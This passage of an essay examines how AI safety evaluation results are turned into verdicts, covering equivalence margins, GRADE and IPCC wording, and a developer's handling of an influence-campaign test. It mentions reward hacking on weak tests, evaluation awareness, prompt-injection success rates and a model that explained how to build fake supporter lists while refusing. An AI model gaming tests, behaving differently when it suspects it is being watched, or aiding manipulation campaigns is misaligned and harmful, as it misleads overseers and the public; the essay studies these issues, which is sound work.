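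The developer may still think that halving sycophancy is worth losing four points of accuracy, and many users might agree. The developer can argue this openly after reporting the failure.

Requiring every part to succeed also protects against false successes. If the training really causes a loss of more than 2 points, the whole interval will fall within the limit by chance at most about 2.5% of the time, however good the sycophancy result is. But a claim with many parts becomes very hard to support. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) tested whether two language models would turn a written theory into more similar programs if it came as explicit instructions rather than connected prose. Each of two hypotheses counted as supported only if 27 criteria held in both versions of the analysis. Even if each criterion independently had a 95% chance of passing, all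 27 would pass in one version only about 25% of the time.

In this case the strict rule made no difference to the verdict, because only 19 of 108 checks passed. One measure moved in the predicted direction in both versions of the analysis, but the change was large enough to count in only one of them. Panossian reported both hypotheses as "not supported" and gave the size of this exception and the disagreement about it. This is a good way to report a partial success when the overall claim fails.

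### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

The verdict on model C leaves open whether the training had any effect. Researchers often wrongly treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim was based on a non-significant result.

No finite study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so researchers compare the effect with an equivalence margin. The usual method, two one-sided tests, has three steps for a margin Δ.

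1. They test the hypothesis that the true effect is −Δ or lower.
2. They test the hypothesis that the true effect is +Δ or higher.
3. If they can reject both, they conclude that the effect lies between −Δ and +Δ, and call it practically equivalent to zero.

With a large sample, researchers can use the estimated effect *d* and its standard error *s* to test two hypotheses, that the true effect is −Δ or lower and that it is Δ or higher. They can reject both at the 5% level if (*d* + Δ)/*s* is above 1.645 and (*d* − Δ)/*s* is below −1.645.

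Lakens applies the method to a claim that seeing organic food makes people harsher in their moral judgements. The original study had about 21 people in each group. A later replication had 95 people in the control group and 89 in the organic group, who gave average ratings of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two test statistics are 3.14 and −2.69. These results are strong enough to reject any effect as large as the margin, which is more informative than reporting only that no effect was found.

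A result passes both tests exactly when the whole 90% interval is inside the margin. Using 90% instead of the usual 95% still keeps the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%, because the true effect cannot be both below −Δ and above +Δ, so at most one of the two hypotheses can be true. Some researchers use the 95% interval as a stricter standard.

The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval can change the verdict. Suppose model C's accuracy fell from 80% to 79.5%, measured on 5,000 questions each time. The 90% interval for the loss runs from −0.8 to 1.8 points, which is inside the 2-point limit. The 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1 points, which is just outside it. A team should therefore state in its plan which interval it will use.

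Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of observations needed. In the sycophancy example, the developer cares only about a loss of accuracy, so it only needs to test against a loss of 2 points. If the training leaves accuracy unchanged and the developer asks 5,000 questions each time, the 90% interval has about an 80% chance of showing that any loss is within that limit. With 1,000 questions each time, the chance is only about 30%.

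*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used a one-sided test like this to study how coding models are trained. Developers often reward these models for writing programs that pass a set of tests, and weak tests accept some programs that are wrong. Zhang trained a small model with weak tests and an identical one with a much larger set of tests, then compared them on new tasks. The model trained with the larger set finished 0.20 points ahead. The upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, so any harm from the weak tests was within the registered margin of 1.5 points. The same held in two other model families.

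This verdict did not mean the weak tests were faultless. They had inflated the model's training reward by 8.37 points, and almost half the programs they wrongly rewarded had real bugs. Zhang limits the reassuring result to average performance on new tasks, for small models after 400 steps of training.

Whether a result shows equivalence also depends on what the researchers count as a separate observation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) examines why training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly more widely. One check used a margin of 0.4 standard deviations, set beforehand, and produced an interval from −0.334 to 0.139, which the paper calls a "bounded absence". But the 195 test items came from only 75 prompts, and the paper acknowledges that the interval no longer falls comfortably within the margin if each prompt counts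 once. The intervals for models A, B and C would likewise be too narrow if the 1,000 prompts were really 50 prompts with small changes of wording.

### Keeping invalid tests apart

None of the five verdicts should apply to a test that could not have answered the question. If only 5% of a model's answers are sycophantic to begin with, the interval for the reduction will almost certainly lie below the 10-point target, and a team that applied the rules mechanically would report "target missed".

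The team should first use its rule for invalid runs to check whether the run was valid, and report "test invalid" if it wasn't. This verdict differs from "undecided" because more prompts of the same kind can resolve an undecided result, but after an invalid test the team needs different prompts.

A validity label can be ambiguous. In Panossian's study, the software marked the whole second stage "INVALID" because three runs had needed a second attempt after a check of stored files timed out. All 320 answers were complete and undamaged, so Panossian treated the data as valid and gave the verdict "not supported". A table in the paper lists the software's flag, the condition of the data and the scientific verdict separately. Panossian's reason for keeping the data is convincing in this case, partly because the hypothesis still failed, so the author gained little by keeping them.

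### Medicine, climate science and psychology

Medical reviewers have the most developed system, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate their certainty in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, list five possible reasons for lowering it:

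- imprecision, which mainly means an interval that crosses an important threshold;
- inconsistency between studies;
- a risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies;
- indirectness, for example when the patients or outcomes differ from those of interest;
- publication bias.

Of GRADE's five factors, only imprecision concerns the width of the interval, which the five verdicts above already cover. An AI version of GRADE would therefore add most on the other four, such as indirectness. A multiple-choice quiz is only indirect evidence of laboratory skill, so evaluators could report that a model's score was clearly below the threshold but that they had low certainty that this ruled out real help to a novice.

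GRADE also has standard wording, set out in guidance from Santesso and colleagues. A treatment with a large benefit "results in a large reduction" if certainty is high, "likely results in" one if it is moderate, and "may result in" one if it is low. If certainty is very low, reviewers write that the evidence is very uncertain. Effect size and certainty are worded separately so that readers don't confuse a large but doubtful effect with a small but well-established one.

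The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, which gives the probability of an outcome, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high, depending on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. An author can therefore have high confidence that something is unlikely. One weakness is that the likelihood terms overlap, since anything "very likely" is also "likely". The five verdicts avoid this because no interval fits two of them.

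In 2019, LeBel and colleagues proposed a scheme for classifying attempts to repeat earlier psychology studies, based on whether the repeat detected an effect (a "signal") and whether its confidence interval includes the original estimate. A repeat that finds a real but much smaller effect is "signal, inconsistent". One that is too imprecise to distinguish the original effect from zero is "no signal, consistent". A simple tally would probably count the first as a success and the second as a failure, which could be misleading.

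The 36% success rate from psychology's 2015 replication project is based on only one possible rule for deciding whether a replication succeeded. The Open Science Collaboration, which ran the project, applied several rules to its 100 replications, and Patil, Peng and Leek added another in 2016.

| A repeat succeeds if... | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| it finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction | 36% |
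| the team that ran it judges that it replicated the original | 39% |
| its 95% interval includes the original estimate | 47% |
| the original and repeat data, combined, show a significant effect | 68% |
| its estimate lies in the range that the original study would predict | 77% |

Some calculations were not possible for all 100 studies, so the percentages are based on slightly different sets, but that cannot explain a range from 36% to 77%. Each rule treats imprecision differently. If the original study was small and imprecise, the predicted range of results is very wide, so almost any repeat will fall within it. Combining the original data with the repeat's carries over any exaggeration in the original.

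None of these figures is the true replication rate. A defender of psychology could quote 77%, and a critic could quote 36%. A fixed scale would not settle which rule is best, but researchers who had adopted one beforehand could not choose between the two figures after seeing both.

### How readers understand the words

Readers may ignore a scale's definitions even when they have them. Budescu, Broomell and Por tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) by showing volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asking what probability the authors had in mind. The volunteers' answers differed substantially from the IPCC's definitions and were generally less extreme. Giving volunteers the table of definitions was not enough to fix this. Printing the numerical range next to the probability word in each sentence worked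 better.

Budescu and colleagues repeated the research in 24 countries and 17 languages, and published the results in 2014. People again understood the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting numerical ranges in the sentence again brought their answers closer to the official meanings and made the terms easier to tell apart.

The participants were members of the public reading about the climate, so a regulator's staff might interpret a system card more accurately. The experiments apply only indirectly to "target missed", which is not a probability, and more directly to words such as "likely" and "unlikely" in a safety report. A developer that writes "very unlikely" to mean less than 10% should expect many readers to imagine a higher figure, unless it prints the number.

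Even experts disagree about what such words should mean. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, mostly specialists in medical reviews. "Likely" was acceptable for moderate certainty, but 52% rejected it for low certainty. Half rejected "appears". GRADE uses "likely" to signal moderate certainty, whereas IPCC reports use it to mean a probability of at least 66%. If an AI developer used the word without defining it, readers would have to guess which meaning was intended.

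### Close calls

Any scale with cut-offs will sometimes give different labels to nearly identical results. Suppose two more models give sycophantic answers to 30% of prompts before training and are tested on 1,000 prompts afterwards. One gives 163 sycophantic answers, with an interval for the reduction of 10.1 to 17.3 percentage points, so it meets the target. The other gives 165, with an interval of 9.8 to 17.2, so its target remains unresolved, although a difference of two answers out of 1,000 should not change anyone's opinion of the training.

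A fixed scale can give different verdicts on nearly identical results. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, grades AI systems from "Poor" to "Excellent" by how many of their responses are unsafe, and "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1%. On 10,000 prompts, a system with 10 unsafe responses would qualify, but one more would disqualify it.

Moving the cut-off can also change the verdict on the same data. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review in which steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If reviewers consider 5 deaths per 1,000 the smallest important difference, the whole interval counts as important and they do not lower their certainty for imprecision. If they choose 10, the interval crosses the threshold and they lower their certainty in an important benefit.

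Some statisticians have concluded that researchers should give up such cut-offs and report only estimates and intervals. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* describes a decade of argument about this and finds narrow agreement that cut-offs are acceptable for decisions if researchers justify them, but should not be used to measure importance. This suits safety tests fairly well, because a company must eventually release a model or hold it back, and it needs a cut-off somewhere to decide.

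The practical remedy is to print the interval beside every label, including in the summary. A reader who sees "target met (10.1 to 17.3)" next to "target unresolved (9.8 to 17.2)" will see how similar the results are. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* anticipates the objection that the label is then redundant, like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. The label still helps because it records how the result compares with a target set in advance, which a busy reader may not remember.

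### Choosing the cut-off or the sample to suit

A developer that controls the target can make it too easy, as with a falsifier, or choose an equivalence margin so wide that almost any result falls within it. Dent and Raftery found that 22% of the British comparisons ruled out an important difference, compared with 2% in an earlier review of American cancer trials. They considered the gap plausible because the trials were of different kinds. But the American review applied one standard margin to every trial, while the British review mostly used the difference each trial was designed to detect, so the margins may explain part of the gap.

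Setting the margin after seeing the data is worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' work, calculates the narrowest margin that each result would satisfy. It calls these margins "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule out larger effects, and does not claim equivalence. Where the bound is too wide to be a sensible margin, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. A less careful team could have presented the same calculation as a successful equivalence test.

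Lakens suggests that researchers who have no better basis for a margin should set it at the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This is reasonable for a psychologist who can afford only 200 participants, but it is a poor rule for AI safety because it would allow a team a wider margin for running fewer prompts. A team that can cheaply run more prompts should base the margin on the smallest amount of harm that would matter.

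Small samples can also hide failures. If the developer had tested model A's accuracy on 1,000 questions instead of 5,000 and found the same percentages, the interval for the loss would have been 0.4 to 7.6 points. The verdict would have changed from "limit broken" to "unresolved", which sounds better but rests on less evidence. To remove the incentive to test on fewer questions, the plan should require the developer to show that the loss is within the limit before claiming success, so that an unresolved result blocks the claim just as a broken limit does.

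The choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of sample. *norregel* compares models' answers about legal figures from before and after their training cut-off. Its main analysis found a difference of 17.8 points. When the researchers compared the same answers with a single target value in both groups, the difference fell to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7, and the verdict changed from "supported" to "inconclusive". They had registered this check in advance and reported it, so readers can see that the headline result depends on how the answers are scored, which the verdict alone would not show.

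### Separating the evidence from the danger

People can mistake a verdict about evidence for a verdict about risk. "Target met" means there is strong evidence that the improvement was large enough, but model A still gives sycophantic answers 15% of the time. Similarly, risk ratings such as Anthropic's "low" and "very low" don't indicate how good the evidence is.

Combining the strength of the evidence and the size of the effect in one grade makes bad decisions more likely. Suppose one evaluation provides strong evidence that a model gives slight help to someone making a nerve agent, and another provides weak evidence that a different model gives a great deal of help. Both might be graded "moderate concern". But the developer of the first model can probably decide now, while the developer of the second should keep its safeguards strong and pay for a better test.

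Two recent AI projects grade a finding separately from the evidence for it. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates how well an AI agent has each of 40 capabilities, including safeguards, on a scale from 0 to 3, and rates the evidence on another scale from E0 to E5b. A strong safeguard that the developer has only described gets a 3 for the capability and E1 for the evidence. Support in the code itself earns E2. The source of the supporting material determines the evidence level, so an enthusiastic judge cannot raise it.

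*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open language models respond to stated scoring rules, has separate columns for whether an effect is detectable and whether it is large enough to matter. For a hypothesis about consistency with the models' stated confidence, the estimate was 0.062, with an interval from 0.029 to 0.095. The entries are "yes" for detection and "clear no" for practical size. Gringras found the same combination for two scaffolds, whose effects were statistically significant but within the registered margin of two points.

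For a dangerous capability, the developer could report how much harm it could do alongside the test result, the result's interval, and how certain the evaluators are that the test measures the capability. An entry might read: "Help to novices with nerve agents: potential harm severe; score 55% (48% to 62%) against a rule-out score of 60%, unresolved; certainty low, because the test was a written quiz." Readers could then disagree with any part without having to guess at the others.

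## Deciding after the result that a test was invalid

A label such as "target missed" is only as reliable as the test it is based on. Under all four views, a test can turn out to be worthless. Gringras, for example, replaced sycophancy items that did not measure sycophancy. The views differ on whether people who have already seen the result may reject the test. Most AI safety tests have faults, and someone who dislikes a score will look harder for them.

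### The test of influence campaigns

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 contains an unusually clear case. The company's compliance framework for the Californian and European rules has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. Tier 2 requires it to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. The model must also have interpersonal skills, such as building relationships by itself, exploiting trust, and changing people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

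To test for this, Anthropic told each model to run a weeks-long campaign across several simulated social media platforms. The model could create or acquire accounts, post messages and track how they performed. The platforms banned accounts and limited activity, so the model had to adapt. In one scenario, it had to use fake grassroots activity to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it had to find divisions between groups in a country and inflame them.

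Anthropic used "helpful-only" versions of the models, which have less of the training that makes Claude refuse harmful requests. It ran each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level. The table combines the September scores with one from the card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released earlier in the summer.

| Helpful-only version of | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
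|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.1 scored in the Tier 2 range, but classified Tier 2 as "inconclusive" for two reasons. The test appeared saturated, so it no longer clearly separated models near the threshold. Claude had also played the targets, so the test could not show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief. Anthropic concluded that the model could handle the operational side of a campaign, but that nobody had established whether such a campaign would work on real people. The fully trained versions refused both tasks.

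### Whether the two reasons hold

Saturation is the weaker reason because, although a test's ceiling can make models of different ability tie, a high score still shows at least that much of whatever ability the test measures. Saturation would undermine the result only if the Tier 2 threshold were so close to the ceiling, or so far above it, that models on both sides of the threshold would score about 29. In that case, Anthropic should not have associated that score with Tier 2. Anthropic does not give the lowest score in its Tier 2 range or explain how it chose the range in its account of the test, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set the range too low.

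The scores don't look much like those of a saturated test either. Mythos 5.1 beat the best earlier model by 5.5 points in one scenario and 2.5 in the other, and fell short of the maximum by 2.5 and 3.5 points respectively. Perhaps no model could earn those last points in practice, but Anthropic doesn't address this. Three weeks later, in its September 22 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was still using the test to rank models, reporting that the helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

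The objection about simulated targets is much stronger. Tier 2 is partly about trust and lasting changes of belief, and a Claude model playing a voter may be easier or harder to win over than a real voter. But this mainly affects the interpersonal half of the Tier 2 definition. The rubric scored how well the model carried out the campaign, and a simulation can show fairly well whether a model can keep a network of fake accounts running despite bans.

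A more exact verdict would therefore have treated the two halves separately, because the test gave substantial evidence that Mythos 5.1 had the operational skills but almost none about its effect on people. To its credit, Anthropic put the Tier 2 range and both of its reasons in the executive summary. But calling the whole tier "inconclusive" makes the evidence on operational skills look weaker than it was.

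### What Anthropic wrote before the high score

Both limits existed before September. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary, Anthropic introduced the test in the card for Claude Mythos Preview and ran it on simulated platforms from the start. It then rebuilt the test for Opus 5 so that models had to find phone numbers and email addresses before creating accounts, could read replies to their posts, and might receive new orders halfway through a campaign. Anthropic also refined the scoring and raised the number of attempts from three to eight.

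When Opus 5 scored 23.5 and 26.0 on this version, Anthropic wrote that the model remained "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation" and would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. In that section of the card, Anthropic described the environment as simulated but did not warn that this limited what the scores could show. It also did not mention a ceiling or Tier 2 there.

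Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points apart in the polarisation scenario. Anthropic treated the score of 26.0 as evidence about what a model could do in a real campaign, but considered the score of 28.5 insufficient, partly because the campaign was not real.

A defender could reply that the test could only ever rule the capability out. If running a campaign is easier in the simulation than on real platforms, a model that struggles in the simulation will probably struggle on real platforms too, but a model that succeeds may still fail with real people. Anthropic used its automated CB-2 tests this way. Its conclusion about Opus 5 also concerned operational steps, which a simulation represents better than it represents trust.

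This is a reasonable defence, and Anthropic's staff may well have reasoned this way. But it depends on the simulation being easier than reality, and Anthropic gave no evidence of that in either section. The company could also have explained the limit in one sentence in the Opus 5 card. Readers would then have known before the high score that no score could establish the whole of Tier 2.

The lack of a published cut-off affects other tests too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the biology results in Anthropic's November card, agreeing that the model had not reached CB-2 but asking what higher number would have triggered the threshold. On the influence test, the score reached the range associated with the threshold, but Anthropic did not declare the threshold crossed.

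Developers can also avoid an unwelcome verdict by changing the threshold. A review of an earlier card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that Anthropic made the CB-2 threshold strictly harder to reach and called the change a clarification in the card but a revision in its own policy. Discounting a test is less drastic, because a better test can still show that the model has crossed the original threshold.

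### A reassuring result that Anthropic also doubted

The September card also includes a contrasting case, SecureBio's DNA screening test, which measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past manufacturers' checks and then assemble into a disease-causing virus. To reach Anthropic's lower level of concern, a model must meet all five of the test's grading criteria for all ten of its pathogens with at least one method. To reach the higher level, it must do so with every method.

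Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria only once, for one pathogen. Every model got full marks on two criteria, which covered aspects of whether a manufacturer could make the fragments and whether they would evade screening. The models differed on the other three, which concerned whether the fragments would assemble into something that worked.

Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly concerned that the scores did not meaningfully indicate whether the designs would be biologically viable, although it could have presented the result as good news. The automatic grader might reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would never produce a functioning virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test from future cards and notes that it raised the same concern in earlier ones.

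The cut-off was also questionable, because a model that reliably succeeded with nine of the ten pathogens would have stayed below the lower level of concern, even though an attacker needs only one.

Anthropic deserves some credit for doubting a reassuring result before this model's score came in. But the doubt had little practical consequence for the company, because it was already applying the CB-1 protections. Accepting the Tier 2 result would have meant announcing that a model had crossed a new threshold. A company would show even-handedness more convincingly if it rejected a reassuring result and then had to add safeguards or delay a release.

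### Whether the doubts are even-handed

Anthropic has questioned reassuring results elsewhere. In the Opus 5 card, it confirmed that it had retired a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish them. Retiring it was sensible, though Anthropic had kept reporting the good scores for several releases before doing so.

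Anthropic was less strict about a fault in its biology tests that could have made Mythos 5.1 look less capable than it is. The helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the harmful or sensitive tasks. Anthropic disclosed this but believed it did not significantly affect the conclusions. That may be right, since the fraction was small, but Anthropic did not estimate how much higher the scores would have been without the refusals.

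A similar problem affects tests of a model's honesty and obedience, because the model may behave better when it recognises a test. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for this by examining the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped something the model did, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with measuring this but complains that it offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

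As with simulated targets, the results may not carry over to the real world. Yet Anthropic kept its "low" verdict on the risk of misconduct by the model, rather than calling it inconclusive. The cases differ because Anthropic also had evidence from pilot use of the model, but it would help to know how much the verdict depended on the audit.

Questioning alarming results more than reassuring ones can seriously mislead readers, even if every objection is true. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. A model that raises no alarm then has an 18% chance of being dangerous. Now suppose a company discounts half the alarms, for reasons unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, but never questions a reassuring result. If readers treat a discounted alarm as no alarm, a model that seems to have passed has a 39% chance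 of being dangerous.

The discounted alarms would still be highly informative. In this example, 89% of the models that triggered them are dangerous, the same share as for the alarms that the company accepted. A good reason for discounting an alarm would lower that figure, but rarely to its level before the test. So a report should include the direction of an inconclusive result, for example with the wording "inconclusive, with a score in the Tier 2 range" instead of just "inconclusive".

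### Who may reject a test, and when

People who favour weighing all the evidence argue that experts must be free to reject a bad measure. If a rule had tied Tier 2 to a score of 28, Anthropic would have had to announce that Mythos 5.1 could secretly change people's beliefs over a long period, even though the test involved no human targets.

Some faults are also discovered only after the results are in. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to test their security, found that it had mislabelled runs in Anthropic's earlier system cards. The models had used extended reasoning in runs marked "without thinking" because a default setting had changed. Gray Swan could not reasonably have listed that fault in advance, and it was right to correct it whether the scores rose or fell.

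Supporters of precommitted falsifiers can accept this and still object to the Tier 2 verdict. Anthropic knew before the test that the targets would be simulated and that the scale ended at 32. It could have written rules such as these, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

- Medians below 20 in both scenarios count as evidence that the model falls short of Tier 2.
- A median of 28 or more in both scenarios counts as evidence that the model has the operational skills Tier 2 requires.
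- No score can show that it has the interpersonal skills, because the targets are simulated.
- If a median passes 30, the company treats the result as a minimum and builds a harder test.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have reported that Mythos 5.1 had the operational skills in simulation and that its interpersonal skills were untested. That is close to what it wrote in the body of the card, but nobody could have suspected it of choosing its objections to suit the score. A registered report would probably have had the same effect, since a reviewer of the plan would want to know what the company would conclude from a score of 30.

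When a test has a fault that nobody foresaw, a company could ask someone who has not seen the scores to examine the test environment, the rubric and some runs by an older model. This reviewer would then judge whether a high score would mean anything and whether a low one would. The reviewer might still be wrong, but the judgement would not depend on which answer the company wanted.

Often, a company can keep the result and explain the problem beside it. Anthropic did this with a result on prompt injection. In one set of coding tests, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 2.68% for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. Of the requests that got a valid response, a safety filter had redirected 95% to an older model, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

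Anthropic kept the unwelcome 9.26% result because users of its products encounter the same redirection. It could have argued that the test hardly measured Fable 5.1 and was therefore invalid. It reported the breakdown in the text instead, which gave readers a reason to interpret the number carefully.

### Noise, a ceiling or a poor proxy

"Inconclusive" can describe three different problems, each of which needs a different new test.

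| Problem | How to recognise it | What would settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The interval around the score includes the cut-off. | More runs of the same test |
| Ceiling | Strong performers score close together near the maximum. | Harder tasks, scored on a scale with room at the top |
| Poor proxy | Nobody knows whether a high scorer could do the real thing, or evidence suggests that it could not. | A test that measures the real outcome, or something much closer to it |

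Anthropic did not cite noise as a reason for its Tier 2 verdict, but readers cannot rule it out. The company reported medians of eight attempts without intervals. If it had published all eight scores, readers could have used the second-lowest and second-highest as the ends of a rough interval, which would contain the true median about 93% of the time. If that interval had stretched well below the Tier 2 range, a few dozen more attempts might have resolved the matter.

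Anthropic could address the ceiling by giving the model larger campaigns and tougher moderators. It could also ask experienced human teams to attempt the same tasks. If professionals who study or counter influence campaigns typically scored 22, a model that scored 29 would be a serious concern, even though the test could not measure much better performance. If the professionals easily scored 32, the tasks would probably be too easy to provide much evidence about Tier 2.

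More attempts or harder simulations would not show whether the model could deceive people. To test that, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to spend several weeks in an online community, knowing that some members may be AI accounts with a hidden aim. The aim would be harmless, such as making people prefer one fictional charity to another. For comparison, some groups would have skilled human persuaders instead, and others would have no persuaders. The researchers would measure trust and beliefs during the study and again a month later, then tell everyone what had happened. Volunteers who expect manipulation may be unusually wary, so a weak effect would not be fully reassuring.

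Such a study should measure not only persuasion but also how often volunteers mention or look up a planted story. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian influence operations now rarely try to change what people believe, and instead try to change what they talk about. Researchers at Clemson University measured how well this works by following fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. A model could therefore run a damaging campaign without changing anyone's beliefs, so Anthropic should consider whether Tier 2 requires more than a harmful campaign needs.

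Evidence from real misuse cannot yet settle the question. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations and other abuses that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1, after the period ended.

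The main problem with the DNA screening test is that it is a poor proxy. Researchers could ask models to design DNA for a harmless virus, have a laboratory build the designs, and compare the grader's scores with which designs work. If high-scoring designs usually worked, the test would be worth keeping. If not, Anthropic would have a stronger reason to drop it.

### What should follow from "inconclusive"

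Supporters of a fixed scale can accept the word "inconclusive" if it has a definite consequence. One option is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until a better test shows otherwise. OpenAI did much the same in August, when it restricted Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

Anthropic has followed this principle for the CB-1 threshold but less clearly for Tier 2. It applied the CB-1 protections to Mythos 5.1 without being sure that the model had CB-1 capabilities. For Tier 2, it promised to keep improving its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test. The card's account of the influence test does not specify a new safeguard, a date for the more realistic test or a result that would settle the matter.

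The fully trained model's refusals give some protection but are not completely reliable. In longer conversations designed to draw out election-related abuse, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 90% of the time without a system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives its model. In one case, it repeatedly refused to create a list of supporters with invented identities but explained how someone could construct one. Anthropic then reported that Opus 5.5 had regressed on longer conversations about influence operations. Because the Tier 2 result was unresolved, the company had good reason to strengthen these safeguards with each release.

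Acting as if a model had crossed the threshold would have drawbacks. Filters strict enough to stop influence campaigns would also block some political organisers, novelists and people who study propaganda. The rule could also discourage testing if an inconclusive test brings new restrictions and an untested model gets none. The same default should therefore apply when there is no valid test.

The response to an invalid test could also depend on what went wrong. If the only problem is noise and more runs would take a few days, the company can wait for them before release. If the model scored near the test's ceiling, the company should act as if the model had crossed the threshold, because the test could only have understated the ability it measures. If the test was a poor proxy, the company could apply safeguards against whatever it did show and set a date for a better test.

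For Mythos 5.1, that would have meant safeguards against running networks of fake accounts, because the model did this well, and a published deadline for a test with human targets. If Anthropic had missed the deadline, the safeguards would have stayed in place.

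## Turning many results into one headline

After setting aside its invalid tests, a developer still has dozens of valid results to summarise. The executive summary of Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 condenses more than 200 pages into four. Many people will read only those four pages or a news story about them.

People who favour weighing all the evidence want experts to write the summary using their own judgment. Supporters of precommitted falsifiers and fixed verdicts want the developer to choose a rule for summarising the results before running the tests. But different rules can produce opposite headlines from the same data.

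### What headlines do to readers in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how often summaries mislead. For *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues reviewed 616 trial reports from December 2006 and selected the 72 with a clearly named main outcome and no statistically significant difference in it. Two readers then checked each of the 72 for spin, including wording that merely drew attention away from this result.

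| Part of the article | Share of the 72 articles with spin |
|---|---|
| Title | 18% |
| Abstract, results | 38% |
| Abstract, conclusions | 58% |
| Main text, results | 29% |
| Main text, discussion | 43% |
| Main text, conclusions | 50% |

Spin was more common where authors interpreted their numbers than where they reported them. In 17 abstracts, the conclusions discussed only the treatment's effectiveness. The sample covers a single month, but the rate of spin in abstract conclusions is high even at the lower end of its 95% interval (46% to 70%).

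Boutron and colleagues could count spin this way only because the trials had a named main outcome. When a system card has dozens of results and no main one, a critic has no equally definite result to compare with the summary.

In a later experiment, Boutron and colleagues tested whether spin changes what clinicians believe. They took abstracts of cancer trials with spin in the conclusions, wrote a second version of each without it, and randomly gave 300 clinicians one version or the other. According to *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a systematic review, the clinicians who read the version with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.35. They also rated the trial as less rigorous, so spin improved the group's opinion of the treatment even though some of them had probably noticed a problem.

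The effect on these clinicians was small and could have been close to zero, but spin had a larger effect on patients. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, showed news stories to 900 members of an online community for patients and caregivers. People who read stories with spin thought the treatment more likely to help than people who read versions without it. The difference was 1.7 points out of 10 for stories about laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation, and 2.3 for later randomised trials. These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary spin, because the researchers chose stories with heavy spin and added warnings to the versions without it.

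Boutron and colleagues suggest that clinicians were harder to mislead partly because they had more experience of research, and partly because abstracts give the design, sample size and effect size. The second explanation is a good reason to put numbers in an executive summary.

Journalists seem to pick up much of their spin from the researchers' own summaries. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* compared 41 trial reports with their press releases and news coverage. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news stories with the same spin. Of the 24 without it, only three had a press release that added spin. Reporters who cover AI probably treat executive summaries much the same way.

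There is less evidence on whether spin changes decisions. Only two of the 35 reports in the systematic review examined how spin affects readers. A government institute could fairly easily adapt the clinicians' experiment to AI by giving regulators two versions of the same system card summary and asking whether they would approve the model.

### When one result affects how far to trust another

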